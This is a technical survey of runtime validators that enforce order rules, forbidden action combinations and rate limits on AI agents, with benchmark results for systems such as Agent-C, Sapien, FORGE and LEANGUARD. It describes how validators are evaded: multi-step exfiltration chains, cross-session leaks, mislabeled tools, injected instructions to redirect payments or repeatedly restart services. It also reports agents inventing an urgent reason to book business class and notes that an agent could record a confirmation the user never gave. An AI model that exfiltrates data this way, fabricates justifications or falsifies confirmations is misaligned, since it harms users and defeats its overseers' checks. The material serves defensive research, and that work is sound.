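*Bounded Agents* combines several of these conditions in an approval token, which an approval service issues for a single action. The token contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the action's type, target and parameters, so an approval to delete C17 can't be used to delete C18. It works only once, in one session, and expires at a set time. The validator requires a token only when a weighted score for irreversibility, reach and data sensitivity exceeds a threshold. In the paper's own tests, the validator rejected tokens that had expired, had already been used, came from another session or were submitted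 with different parameters. But the hash doesn't change when a customer's email address does, so cancelling an approval after such a change still requires a separate rule.

### Forbidden combinations

Some rules require an earlier event to be absent. An agent may need to read confidential files for one part of its work and send external email for another, but a session that contains both could leak a file. In past-time logic, the ban needs two formulas, because either action could come first:

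```
send_external     → not once read_confidential
read_confidential → not once send_external
```

*Bounded Agents* calls this composition closure. Its validator sorts tools into action types such as "read", "write" and "send externally", records which types the session has already used, and denies any action that would complete a banned pair. The second formula is stricter than the threat requires, since an email already sent can't contain a file the agent reads afterwards.

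An attacker can avoid a banned pair by adding a step. The agent could read a confidential file, write its contents into a shared document, and send that document to a colleague through an internal channel. If the company needs to allow each pair of these actions, it can ban the ordered sequence instead:

```
send_internal → not once (write and once read)
```

The ban applies even if other calls come in between. *Bounded Agents* keeps the ordered history of action types and searches it for each banned sequence. A counter for each sequence would also work:

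```
on a proposed action of type a:
    deny if a and any type in used form a banned pair
    deny if a is the last missing step of a banned sequence
on an allowed action of type a:
    used.add(a)
    for each banned sequence whose next step is a:   advance its counter
```

At the support desk, a ban on combining "change permissions" with "delete" would deny the deletion of C18 at 38 s because of the role grant at 30 s. The validator wouldn't need any information about the customers to apply this ban, so for the rest of the session it would also deny a deletion that C17 had properly requested. The role grant would still run, because the ban only blocks the second action in a pair.

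A ban can be narrower if it depends on the arguments and results of tool calls. In Anand and colleagues' travel example, if a distance check returns less than 500 km, the rule bans flights on that route, but not on others, for the rest of the session. Kamath and colleagues' language can ban one tool call from following another, with conditions on the arguments of both calls but not on their results. Such a ban therefore couldn't depend on whether the file contained anything confidential.

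Older access-control systems have similar rules. Under the Brewer–Nash model, also called the Chinese Wall, someone who has seen one company's files loses access to its competitor's. Dynamic separation of duty stops a person from activating two conflicting roles in one session. *Bounded Agents* applies the idea to types of action, and suggests writing the list of bans in four steps:

1. Assign every tool to one action type.
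2. List the outcomes to prevent, with their severity.
3. For each outcome, find the shortest series of actions that produces it, and ban a pair or an ordered sequence from that series.
4. Calculate the share of listed outcomes that the bans cover.

The lists can be short. For an office environment with 32 tools, the paper's seven pairs and eight sequences covered every outcome it had listed. The percentage in the last step doesn't account for outcomes that nobody thought of.

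### Two guarantees and their assumptions

*Bounded Agents* proves one guarantee for banned pairs and another for banned sequences. (It also proves a theorem about delegation, which is a separate matter.)

The guarantee for pairs assumes that every outcome to be prevented requires two particular types of action in the same session. Leaking a file, for example, requires reading it and sending it. If the list bans at least one necessary pair for each outcome, no series of allowed actions can produce any of the outcomes. A series that did would have to include both actions of a banned pair, but the validator would have denied the later action because the earlier one was already in the record.

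For sequences, the guarantee is that no series of allowed actions contains a banned sequence in the banned order. The proof is that the validator always denies the action that would complete the sequence. This guarantee is weaker than the one for pairs because it rules out only the listed sequences, and an unlisted sequence could still lead to the same harm.

Both proofs follow almost directly from how the check works, so their practical value depends on whether a company can meet the three assumptions.

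The list of bans must be complete. *Bounded Agents* tested this on InjecAgent, a public collection of 1,054 attack cases, including 544 attempts to steal data. None of these attempts succeeded with the full list, but removing a single banned pair raised their success rate to 39.9%.

A list can also be incomplete because a tool has the wrong label. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through using two data-export tools that the setup had labeled "write". An existing ban would have blocked both tools if they had been labeled "send externally". A list of pairs also can't cover harm that takes only one action. In InjecAgent's other category, direct harm, 60.4% of attacks still succeeded with the full list. The deletion of C18 is this kind of harm, so the company needs the prerequisite rule to prevent it.

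The validator must also approve actions one at a time. Otherwise, if one sub-agent tries to read a confidential file while another tries to send an email, both actions can pass, as the two transfers of 60 did.

Finally, the bans must stay fixed during the session. If someone lifts the ban on reading and sending after the agent has read the file, the email goes out. *Bounded Agents* allows exceptions to banned pairs, but not to banned sequences, for tasks that need both actions. The user's declared task determines these exceptions before the session starts, and the model can't change them. Each exception covers the whole session, so a user who asks the agent to email one confidential report to an auditor may also make it possible for an attacker to have a different report sent elsewhere.

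The guarantees hold only within a single session, so an agent that reads a file in one session and sends it in the next gets past the check. The paper lists this among its limitations.

*Bounded Agents* also tested the complete system, which includes approval tokens and a check against the declared task, on AgentDojo. The test inserted the attacker's call straight after the agent's first legitimate call. The system reduced the success rate of attacks that tried to send out data or money from between 75 and 100%, depending on the domain, to zero. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person giving approvals and by 13.9 points when it denied every call that needed approval. The inserted attacks didn't adapt to refusals, though a real attacker might.

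Eighteen attacks of other kinds succeeded in 609 runs. Four of these deleted files, which the paper attributes to a missing ban on combining "read" and "delete". That ban would have stopped them, but it seems a poor rule for most jobs because the agent could only delete files if it hadn't read anything first.

### Rules that are too loose

Anand and colleagues note that translating written procedures into formal rules is difficult even for experts. A common error is to check that the right kind of event happened without checking whom it concerned. In one of Kamath and colleagues' tests, a customer identifies herself correctly and then tries to return a laptop from someone else's order. If the agent objects, she claims that the other account is also hers and that she has forgotten its email address. When AgentSpec enforced the shop's policies, the agent authenticated her and then tried to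 fetch the order details without checking who owned the order. Kamath and colleagues' own rule compared the order's owner with the authenticated customer and stopped the call.

Rules can also be too loose because evidence never expires. In Kamath and colleagues' language, a "before" rule holds if a suitable call occurred at any earlier point, so one successful lookup allows access to the customer's orders for the rest of the session.

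A rule can also require evidence that the agent can make up. Anand and colleagues' travel policy permits business class only for an urgent reason and when economy is full. They found that agents often invented an urgent reason and tried to book business class. A rule that only requires the "reason" argument to contain some text would accept the invented reason, so the rule must also check that the reason came from the user's request or a tool result.

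Errors in logical connectives are harder to spot. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write rules from the shop's policy, and they print one example. It contains six conditions, each requiring the agent to fetch the customer's details before a particular action, such as cancelling an order or returning items. The model joined the conditions with "or", but they needed "and". In this language, a "before" condition holds automatically if the later action never happens. If a session contained no exchange, for example, the group would hold even if the agent cancelled an order without fetching any details. Kamath and colleagues regard the six conditions as superfluous because the rules for other tools already cover them, so the error may have had no effect in their tests.

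### Rules that are too strict

The shop's policy lets customers identify themselves by email address or by name and postcode. As printed, the rule that Claude wrote accepts only the email lookup, so it would block customers who properly identified themselves by name and postcode. It also doesn't compare the customer numbers, so it could allow calls it should block. The printed listing may be incomplete, however, since Kamath and colleagues call the rule correct, and Claude's rules scored the same as the hand-written ones on the shop's ordinary tasks.

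The hand-written rule accepts both methods, but the position of its "or" matters too. These two formulas look similar:

```
always (read_details(c) → once email_ok(c) or once name_ok(c))

always (read_details(c) → once email_ok(c))
   or  always (read_details(c) → once name_ok(c))
```

The upper formula accepts either identification method for each customer, while the lower one requires the same method for every customer in the session. The hand-written rule has the lower form, which works as intended when each session serves one customer. If an agent served two, one identified by email and the other by name, the validator would block it from reading the second customer's details.

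Chaining rules together can also forbid more than the author intended. Suppose that a deletion needs a manager's approval and that the manager should approve it only after the customer passes verification. Two separate rules, "approval before deletion" and "verification before approval", would enforce this order. But the second also applies to approvals for other purposes, so a manager couldn't approve a discount for an unverified customer. A single nested rule affects deletions only:

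```
delete(c) → once (approved(c) and once verified(c))
```

### Prerequisites that nobody can meet

A deadlock occurs when the agent needs an event that can't happen. If verification requires a code sent to C17's email address and C17 has lost access to that mailbox, no sequence of calls leads to the deletion. Two sensible rules can also cause a deadlock when combined. If the company classes verify_identity as a "read" and bans reading and deleting in the same session, the verification required before a deletion also prevents that deletion.

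An outage has the same effect. *Bounded Agents* denies any action when the evidence it needs is missing, or when the validator can't reach the store where it records its decisions. This default is sensible for deletions but would be worse for a call that shuts down a leaking service.

The agent may not be able to tell a deadlock from a step it has forgotten. Anand and colleagues found that when a validator blocks a call without naming a permitted next step, the agent may keep proposing blocked calls and never finish its task. American Express (2026), in *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails*, recommends returning a structured refusal that names the missing prerequisite, such as the approval required before a transfer. The agent can then complete the step, change its plan or pass the case to someone else. This helps when the agent has forgotten a step, but if C17's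 mailbox is inaccessible, a "verification missing" refusal only sends the agent back to a verification that can't succeed.

MENTOR tries to detect dead ends earlier. It treats the session as a game in which the agent chooses a call and the environment chooses the result, and it works out in advance which calls break a rule immediately or make a later breach unavoidable. The validator blocks those calls and suggests others that bring the task closer to completion. Prerequisite rules don't specify what the agent must finish, since an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. Anand and colleagues therefore add obligations, such as a successful booking before the session ends.

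At the support desk, such a validator could intervene before the agent changed C17's email address if the change would cancel the only verification the customer could give. The rules would have to include the fact that the customer had no other way to verify, and a company often learns that a customer has lost a mailbox only when verification fails. The agent therefore needs a tool for handing the case to a person, and calls to that tool should have no prerequisites.

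## Systems that enforce order rules, and their measured results

A single prerequisite rule takes a few lines of code. But a shop's or airline's written policy contains dozens of rules that can interact, so a validator needs a general way to check a proposed call against all of them. Four recent systems each use a different method: a logic solver, an automaton, a graph of events, and a checker with a machine-verified proof of correctness.

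### A solver that looks for a permitted continuation

Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, adds each call the model proposes to the end of the trace, then turns the trace and the rules into logical formulas. It runs Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, to check whether some continuation of the trace would satisfy every rule. If one would, Agent-C allows the call.

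One rule requires the agent to look up a customer by email before opening that customer's order. In a test case, a simulated customer called Sofia Li wants to return a camera from order W8855135. Suppose the model proposes to open the order straight away:

1. Agent-C adds the call to the empty trace as event 1 and reads the order's owner from the shop's database.
2. The rule becomes a formula: some event before event 1 is an email lookup that returned this owner.
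3. Future calls can only come after event 1, so no continuation makes the formula true. Z3 finds a contradiction, and Agent-C discards the call.
4. The model generates another call. If it looks up Sofia's email address, the lookup becomes event 1, and a later request to open the order satisfies the formula.

The same method handles rules that require a later call. If the agent must close every file it opens, Agent-C still lets it open a file, because a closing call can follow. If the agent tries to finish while a file is open, no permitted continuation remains, and Agent-C ends the session with an error.

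With an open-weight model, Agent-C can delete the text of a refused call and make the model choose again from the same point, with a penalty on the choice that failed. This requires probabilities that commercial providers don't expose, so Agent-C resends the whole prompt to their models. In a test with the small open model Qwen3-8B, deleting and retrying used up to 40% fewer input tokens than resending the prompt, and completed 42.1% of shop tasks rather than 36.5%.

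Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which a language model plays the customers of a shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). For each business, they added 17 attacks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another person's order. They ran every task and attack three times. The table gives percentages.

| Agent | Shop: rules kept | Shop: tasks done | Airline: rules kept | Airline: tasks done | Harmful attacks, shop / airline |
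|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 29.4 / 11.8 |
| With Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-5 | 91.9 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 38.0 | 3.9 / 2.0 |
| With Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 42.8 | 0 / 0 |

The paper's main result is that conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent kept the rules, rose from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5. The two starting figures match an average over all 199 tasks, including the 34 attacks. On ordinary shop tasks, both models kept the rules more than 90% of the time unaided.

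Part of the increase in completed tasks probably comes from how completion is defined. A task counts as done only if the agent kept the rules, so an unguarded agent that makes the right booking but skips a required step scores zero.

With the open model Qwen3-32B, the researchers also compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, for which they wrote the rules themselves, and with DynaGuard, a language model that checks each call against the written policy. On the shop tasks, the agent kept the rules in 100% of cases and completed 53.3% of the tasks with Agent-C, compared with 84.1% and 37.4% with AgentSpec, 77.1% and 9.6% with DynaGuard, and 37.7% and 25.5% with no guard. On the airline tasks, it completed slightly more with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%).

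An ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no guard. Agent-C allows Z3 up to two minutes per check and discards the call if Z3 doesn't find a permitted continuation.

### An automaton that tracks the user's task

Sapien's rules describe the sequences of calls that a task permits. Suppose a user asks an agent to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and to answer a question from Bob. In simplified notation, Tiffany and colleagues would express the rules like this:

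```
(search_emails@inv . forward_email(Acme invoice found in inv))
   ||
(search_emails@bob . reply_email(Bob's question found in bob))
```

A dot means "then", and `||` means the agent must do both parts but may mix their steps. The label `@inv` stores the result of a search under the name `inv`.

Sapien compiles this pattern into an automaton, a set of states that represent stages of the task, with the calls that lead from one state to the next. A call can match the pattern in more than one place. If the agent searches for "Bob", Sapien can't yet determine which of the two searches this was, because the pattern doesn't restrict the search terms. It therefore keeps both possibilities, each with its own stored results.

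| Proposed call | What `inv` and `bob` may contain afterwards |
|---|---|
| search_emails("Bob") | `inv` has the Bob results, or `bob` does |
| search_emails("Acme") | `inv` has Bob and `bob` has Acme, or the reverse |
| forward_email(message 9) | `inv` has Acme and `bob` has Bob |
| reply_email(message 7) | the same, and the task is complete |

Message 9 appears only in the Acme results, so forwarding it rules out the possibility that `inv` contains the Bob results. Sapien denies a call when none of the remaining possibilities permits it, so it would deny an attempt to forward a message that neither search had returned.

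Some requests don't contain enough detail for a full pattern. If the user writes "do the tasks on my TODO list", Sapien lets the agent fetch the list, and a model writes the rest of the rules once the list arrives. Rules can also depend on a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, using the same model as agent and rule writer in each run. The rules disallowed 93 to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62 to 85% on Toolathlon. Each model faced only 40 attacks on Toolathlon, so the differences there are weak evidence that one model writes better rules than another.

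These percentages describe the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the agent, so a model that ignores some injections would do better. More than 80% of the attacks that remained possible on each benchmark depended on meaning, usually the content of a message or file that the agent was allowed to write. For example, a rule about the order of calls can't detect a Toolathlon attack that changes a job candidate's rejection to a strong recommendation in a summary the user asked for.

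The agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Sapien than without it. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks that all four models attempted, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 of 80 without it.

The main drawback is the time needed to write the rules. On AgentDojo, the average task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without it. Writing the rules took about two thirds of the time with Sapien. The relative delay was smaller on Toolathlon, where the average rose from 548 to 679 seconds with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Tasks there are longer, and on those the agent completed both with and without Sapien, it needed about a fifth fewer steps when it could see the rules.

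### A graph of what led to each action

When several agents are working, an approval can come before an action in the trace but be unrelated to it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which records events in a graph that links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. The rules are written in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from known ones.

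Their clearest example of an order rule comes from MALADE, in which five agents investigate whether a category of drugs is associated with a health problem. The agent that queries the US Food and Drug Administration's label database, FDAHandler, must first get approval from a supervisor. In simplified form, the rule is:

```
Allow(a) if
    a is a request to api.fda.gov
    and a comes from FDAHandler
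    and a depends on an approval in the same agent session
    and the user has the role "fda-access"
```

Suppose FDAHandler sends a query without asking for approval. The query meets every condition except the third, because no path in the graph leads from it back to an approval, so FORGE blocks it. FDAHandler then calls the registration tool and receives a confirmation, which becomes a new event. Its second attempt at the query depends on that event, so FORGE can derive `Allow`. If another agent later delegates a question to a new FDAHandler session, that session needs its own approval, even though the log already contains one.

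Agents based on GPT-4.1 made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none in 15 runs with it. They reached the correct answer in all 30 runs. The average run took 67.3 seconds with FORGE and 59.4 seconds without it. The test shows that FORGE can make agents complete a required step, but because every run still succeeded, it doesn't show whether the approval step would stop an unjustified query.

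FORGE treats every model output as dependent on all the messages the model received, since nobody can observe which ones influenced it. Palumbo and colleagues regard the extra dependencies as conservative because they lead to more blocking, which is true for a rule that blocks emails influenced by secret files. But a rule that requires an approval could accept one given for a different action, so it also has to check what the approval covered.

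FORGE was tested on 50 airline and 114 shop tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with each task run four times each with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It raised the average success rate from 74.7 to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4% on shop tasks. GPT-5.2 improved most, from 63.0 to 77.5% on airline tasks, while Gemini's rate fell slightly. The airline gains came mainly from tasks in which FORGE blocked something, probably because a wrongly cancelled booking ruins the task, whereas a refusal lets the agent try again. FORGE increased the average time for an airline task from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds, and a typical check took less than a millisecond.

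A test on AgentDojo with the older model GPT-4o shows how much the choice of rules matters. All four agents in the table repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence against injections.

| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks done |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A list of permitted tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, blocking most consequential calls after untrusted data | 0.6% | 33.2% |
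| FORGE, checking the user's request and the source of each target | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Both sets of FORGE rules stopped nearly all attacks, but the broader set also blocked most of the agent's legitimate work. With the narrower set, which checks individual targets, the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks. Compared with the list of permitted tools, the narrower set lowered task completion by 11 percentage points and successful attacks by about two points. That trade would be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for calendar entries.

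### A checker with a machine-verified proof

A validator can also fail because of an error in the code that evaluates its rules. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by writing the rules and the checker in Lean, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs. The rules use `once`, `since` and an operator for the previous relevant event, and can restrict each operator to events about the same customer or order.

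In their example, a shop customer wants to exchange an item. Text hidden in a tool's output tells the agent to charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card, and the agent proposes the exchange. LEANGUARD collects facts from the shop's database and its own record of earlier events, then checks the requirements:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| The order belongs to the verified customer | met |
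| The payment card is on the customer's account | not met |
| The customer confirmed this exact exchange | not met |

LEANGUARD denies a tool call if any requirement fails. The agent then asks the customer, who confirms a corrected exchange on a separate screen. The confirmation is valid for one call, with only the arguments the customer confirmed. LEANGUARD records the exchange as reserved before the tool runs, so an agent that retries after a timeout can't repeat it.

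LEANGUARD also denies a call if a fact is missing. Otherwise, a rule such as "the order has not been exchanged before" could pass because the database failed to respond and the program treated the missing response as "no".

The proof shows that the checker allows a call only if the history satisfies the formal meaning of the rules. Lean checks the proof once, when the developers build the policy, so it adds no work to individual calls. The proof doesn't show that the rules match the shop's written policy, or that the facts are accurate. In the experiments, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect evidence that a customer had agreed. Such errors are probably more common than bugs in the few lines of code that evaluate `once`.

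Sankar and colleagues ran 278 τ²-bench tasks with each of five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without a guard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LEANGUARD, they made none. The two guarded versions stopped 1,702 calls in total, but that number overstates the danger because many were repeated attempts or malformed calls that would have failed anyway.

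The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a guard and 70.9% when LEANGUARD's refusals included an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. When the refusals included no explanation, the rate fell to 68.9%, a drop that is harder to attribute to chance.

LEANGUARD reduced attacks more dramatically, but much of the protection came from withholding permissions, which doesn't require a session history. On DTap, a collection of attacks on agents in areas such as finance and medicine, the researchers let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely changed anything, the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4% and the agents did as well as before on ordinary tasks.

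### Triggers, and rules for agent skills

A rule format can be much simpler. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, divide each rule into an event that activates it, a condition, and an action for the validator to take:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

This rule pauses any transfer to someone outside the family until the user has inspected it. A rule can also stop the agent, make it reconsider, or run a predefined action. The format is easy to read, but a programmer has to write `is_to_family_member`, which is the difficult part. A condition can depend on earlier events only if its code has access to them. In a test with coding agents, AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe operations, and its checks took milliseconds.

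Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, apply history checks to skills, the packages of instructions, scripts and tools that companies publish for agents. Skills often come with written conditions that no program enforces. In one case, an agent estimated a camera's movement from dashcam video and used the estimate to mark moving objects. The written rules required a check of any such intermediate result before another skill used it:

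```
for every result x that needs checking:
    use(x) → once checked(x)
```

The agent had checked the format of its final output, but never the estimate. VIGIL works out which file each call produced and used, so a check of the final output doesn't count as a check of the estimate. Like Agent-C, it passes the trace and rules to a solver. When the trace conflicts with the rules, the solver identifies the events responsible.

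On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. On a measure that combines the two, it scored 15.8 points higher than the best existing system. It also found 34 confirmed violations in 216 runs with published skills, one of which exposed a defect in NVIDIA's specifications that the company acknowledged. One wrong alarm in ten may be acceptable in an audit, but a validator that blocked a call on every alarm would regularly interrupt legitimate work. VIGIL also misses actions inside a script that don't appear as tool calls.

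### What "100% conformance" measures

Kamath and colleagues prove that every session Agent-C allows to finish normally satisfies its encoded rules. They then measure conformance by checking the finished traces against the same policies they had encoded. If both steps interpret a policy the same way, a working implementation can only score 100%, and that score provides no evidence about whether the interpretation is right.

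For example, the shop's written policy allows a refund to a gift card only if the card is already on the customer's account, but the encoded condition accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its identifier. Unless another rule or the refund tool checks who owns the card, a refund to an attacker's gift card would pass, and a scorer using the same condition would count it as conforming.

Confirmation has a similar weakness. The agent had a tool called action_confirmed, which records in the trace that the user has approved an action. If the agent called it without asking the user, the trace would still satisfy a rule that requires the call.

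Sankar and colleagues count violations of the formal rules and also use a language model to judge whether each run broke the original written policy. With LEANGUARD and its explanations in place, there were no violations of the formal rules, but the model still flagged 6.5% of runs, compared with 9.7% without a guard. The researchers audited 88 flagged runs and found some breaches of requirements that nobody had formalised, some false confirmations, and some mistakes by the model. For example, the model had wrongly flagged 18 roaming activations in the telecom tasks, which LEANGUARD had allowed because the customer's line was abroad. The true rate of policy violations is therefore unclear, but the audit shows that it was above zero.

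The attacks are better evidence for Agent-C than its conformance score, because Kamath and colleagues listed the harmful calls for each attack by hand, separately from the rules. None of the 34 attacks succeeded, but the sample is small. Even if it were a random sample of what attackers try, the true success rate could be as high as about 8%.

The comparisons with unguarded agents are also becoming outdated. Newer models have replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the Qwen3 family. Anthropic has since released version 5.5 of both Claude models that Tiffany and colleagues tested. A validator that blocks every violation of its rules will also do so for a new model, but the new model may break fewer rules on its own or respond differently when a call is blocked. Greater capability doesn't necessarily mean fewer violations. On DTap, direct attacks on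 unguarded agents succeeded 46.7% of the time with the smallest Qwen model and 74.4% with one more than ten times its size, but 40.3% with the largest and newest.

### Who writes the rules

A developer who writes rules by hand can inspect the tools and the database, test the rules, and keep them unchanged. This is manageable for an agent with one job. LEANGUARD's policies for τ²-bench contain 45 rules covering 43 tools, in 583 lines of code. A model wrote the first draft and the researchers corrected it. Two of the final rules were still stricter than the written policy, and 164 of the blocked calls violated only those two, so human review doesn't guarantee that the rules match the policy exactly.

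Leaving the translation entirely to a model saves more work. The rules that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for Agent-C matched the hand-written ones on ordinary tasks, but Kamath and colleagues didn't report how the model's rules handled the attacks, where a missing condition is more likely to matter. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules for household robots. The rules raised few false alarms, with a precision of 95.56%, but missed 29% of the hazards. This pattern is dangerous because an owner would notice frequent false alarms but might never notice a missing rule.

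Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the policy document has been translated into at least one formal rule, and that every formal rule has a basis in the document. The first check could reveal a missing hazard, and the second could reveal a restriction the model invented. Datalog also lets a developer look for contradictory or redundant rules before any agent runs.

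A model that reads the user's request, as in Sapien, can write much narrower rules than a company policy contains. People writing a company policy can't know in advance that today's only legitimate email will be a reply to Bob about one message. But the model writes the rules before it has seen any data, and it sometimes guesses wrong. In one test, its rule required "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database entry was "London Luxury". Another rule blocked a change to a rent payment because the user had called it a standing order and the bank's data listed it as a single payment. A rule can also be too broad. If two people called Bob have written to the user, "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either.

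Each request produces new rules, and nobody reviews them before they take effect. An error in one affects only a single task, but it is harder to find and fix than an error in a shared policy. Rules generated from the user's request also can't replace company policy, because the customer may be the attacker. A support desk could require the agent to follow both. The company's rule would establish whose account the agent may delete, and the rule generated from the request would prevent it from deleting an account when the customer only asked for a refund.

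### What the agent learns from a refusal

The systems give the agent very different amounts of information about why a call failed. Their success measures also differ, so the last column can't be used to rank them.

| System | What the agent receives | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | A chance to regenerate the call; an error message if it keeps failing | Agents completed as many or more tasks than unguarded agents |
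| Sapien on Toolathlon | The failed argument, and the code of the failed test | 84% of blocks resolved within one retry |
| Sapien on AgentDojo | The same | An allowed call followed 31% of denials |
| FORGE on MALADE | An explanation of the denial | Agents obtained approval and retried; all 15 answers were correct |
| LEANGUARD without explanation | A statement that the call did not run | Agents recovered 5.5% of denied actions |
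| LEANGUARD with explanation | The failed rule and a hint | Agents recovered 9.1% of denied actions |

Whether an agent recovers from a denial depends heavily on what was missing. The MALADE agents only needed to call one more tool, which they had access to. On AgentDojo, most denials concerned the action the user had asked for, such as changing the amount of a payment. If the generated rule mistakenly rejects the correct amount, a better explanation won't help. Of the 20 tasks in which Sapien denied something, 11 failed. Tiffany and colleagues also show the agent the complete rules at the start, so it can often plan around them before any denial.

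Only LEANGUARD directly compares the same models on the same tasks with and without explanations of blocked calls. Explanations reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised recovered actions from 34 to 48. Task success improved for four of the five models, but the overall gain of two percentage points could be due to chance. The largest model did worse with explanations, but they probably had little to do with it, since the model received no denial in most of the tasks that changed from success to failure.

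Explanations might also help an attacker who controls the agent, because the code of a failed test shows exactly what would pass. Sapien's security figures reflect this risk, since the agent that searched for ways around the rules was given them. The risk is greater if a rule accepts evidence that the agent can create itself. A message that "confirmation is missing" could prompt the agent to record a confirmation instead of asking for one. LEANGUARD avoids this by accepting confirmations only from a separate screen.

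A validator can also correct a denied call. Sankar and colleagues had Lean search for a small change that the rules would permit in each of 252 calls denied because of a wrong argument. It found one for 88 calls, typically in two milliseconds, along with a proof that the new call was allowed. Most of the corrections changed a refund to go back to the original payment method.

The researchers ran this search on recorded sessions, so no agent received the corrections. A permitted call may also not be what the user wants. If a budget has 40 left and the agent proposes to spend 70, reducing the payment to 40 satisfies the budget rule, but the supplier might not accept a partial payment. Someone therefore also has to write a separate rule specifying which changes preserve the user's intention.

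## Rate limits and budgets

Order rules determine whether an agent may make a call, but not how many times. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an instruction planted in a log file makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission to restart it, so every call passes, but the constant restarts make the service unusable. A rate limit would cap the number of restarts in a given period. A budget caps a total that doesn't reset with time, such as $500 of refunds in one session.

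### Three ways to count calls in a minute

The fixed window is the simplest method. It splits time into minutes by the clock and counts each minute separately. With a limit of 10:

```
on a proposed call at time t:
    w = the minute that t falls in
    if w is not the stored window:   window = w, count = 0
    deny if count = 10
    count = count + 1
```

The validator stores two numbers, the current window and its count. It can allow too many calls around the boundary between windows. If an agent makes 10 calls at 59 s and 10 more at 61 s, the validator counts them in different minutes and allows all 20 within about two seconds.

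A sliding window looks back 60 seconds from each call instead:

```
on a proposed call at time t:
    remove every entry in times that is 60 s old or older
    deny if times has 10 entries
    add t to times
```

At 61 s the ten calls from 59 s are still in the list, so the validator denies further calls until 119 s. The validator must store the time of every recent call, which takes very little space for ten deletions a minute but more for 10,000 reads an hour for each of a thousand users.

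A common compromise stores only the counts for the current and previous minute, and assumes that the previous minute's calls were evenly spread. This stops the burst at the boundary, but the assumption can be wrong. If the agent makes ten calls at 59 s, the validator estimates at 118 s that almost none of them were in the last minute and allows nine more, for a total of 19 calls in 59 seconds.

The token bucket separates the size of a burst from the long-run rate. The bucket holds up to b tokens and refills at r tokens per second, and each call takes one. (These tokens are permits. They have nothing to do with the pieces of text, also called tokens, that model providers bill for.)

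```
on a proposed call at time t:
    tokens = the smaller of b and tokens + r × (t − last)
    last = t
    deny if tokens < 1
    tokens = tokens − 1
```

The validator again stores two numbers, the tokens left and the time of the last update. The bucket holds at most b tokens at the start of a period of length T and gains at most rT during it. Every call uses one token, and the bucket can't go below zero, so at most b + rT calls can run in that period.

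A token bucket with a capacity of 5 that gains one token every 10 seconds allows up to 5 + 6 = 11 calls in a minute, which is more than the refill rate of six a minute. The agent reaches this limit by making five calls at 0 s and then one every 10 seconds through 60 s. To guarantee at most ten calls in any minute at the same refill rate, the capacity has to be 4.

| Method | What it stores | Most calls in 2 s | Most calls in 60 s |
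|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 10 a minute | a window and a count | 20 | 20 |
| Sliding window, 10 a minute | up to 10 times | 10 | 10 |
| Token bucket, capacity 5, one token per 10 s | tokens left and a time | 5 | 11 |

For dangerous calls, the size of the burst often matters more than the rate. At the support desk, a cap of two deletions a minute let the agent delete two of the three strangers' accounts. A token bucket that holds one token and adds one every 30 seconds has the same long-run rate, but would have allowed only the first deletion, at 38 s. The agent could try again at 68 s, so the bucket helps only if somebody intervenes within those 30 seconds.

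With any of these methods, the validator has to check and update the counter in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two transfers of 60 could both pass the check before either is counted, and together they would break a limit of 100.

### The most damage a limit allows

If each call can do at most h of harm, the total harm in a period T is at most h × (b + rT). For example, an agent that can refund up to $50 at a time and has the bucket from the table can refund at most $50 × (b + rT) in that period.

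| Time until somebody stops the agent | Most refunds | Most money lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 11 | $550 |
| 1 hour | 365 | $18,250 |
| 8 hours | 2,885 | $144,250 |

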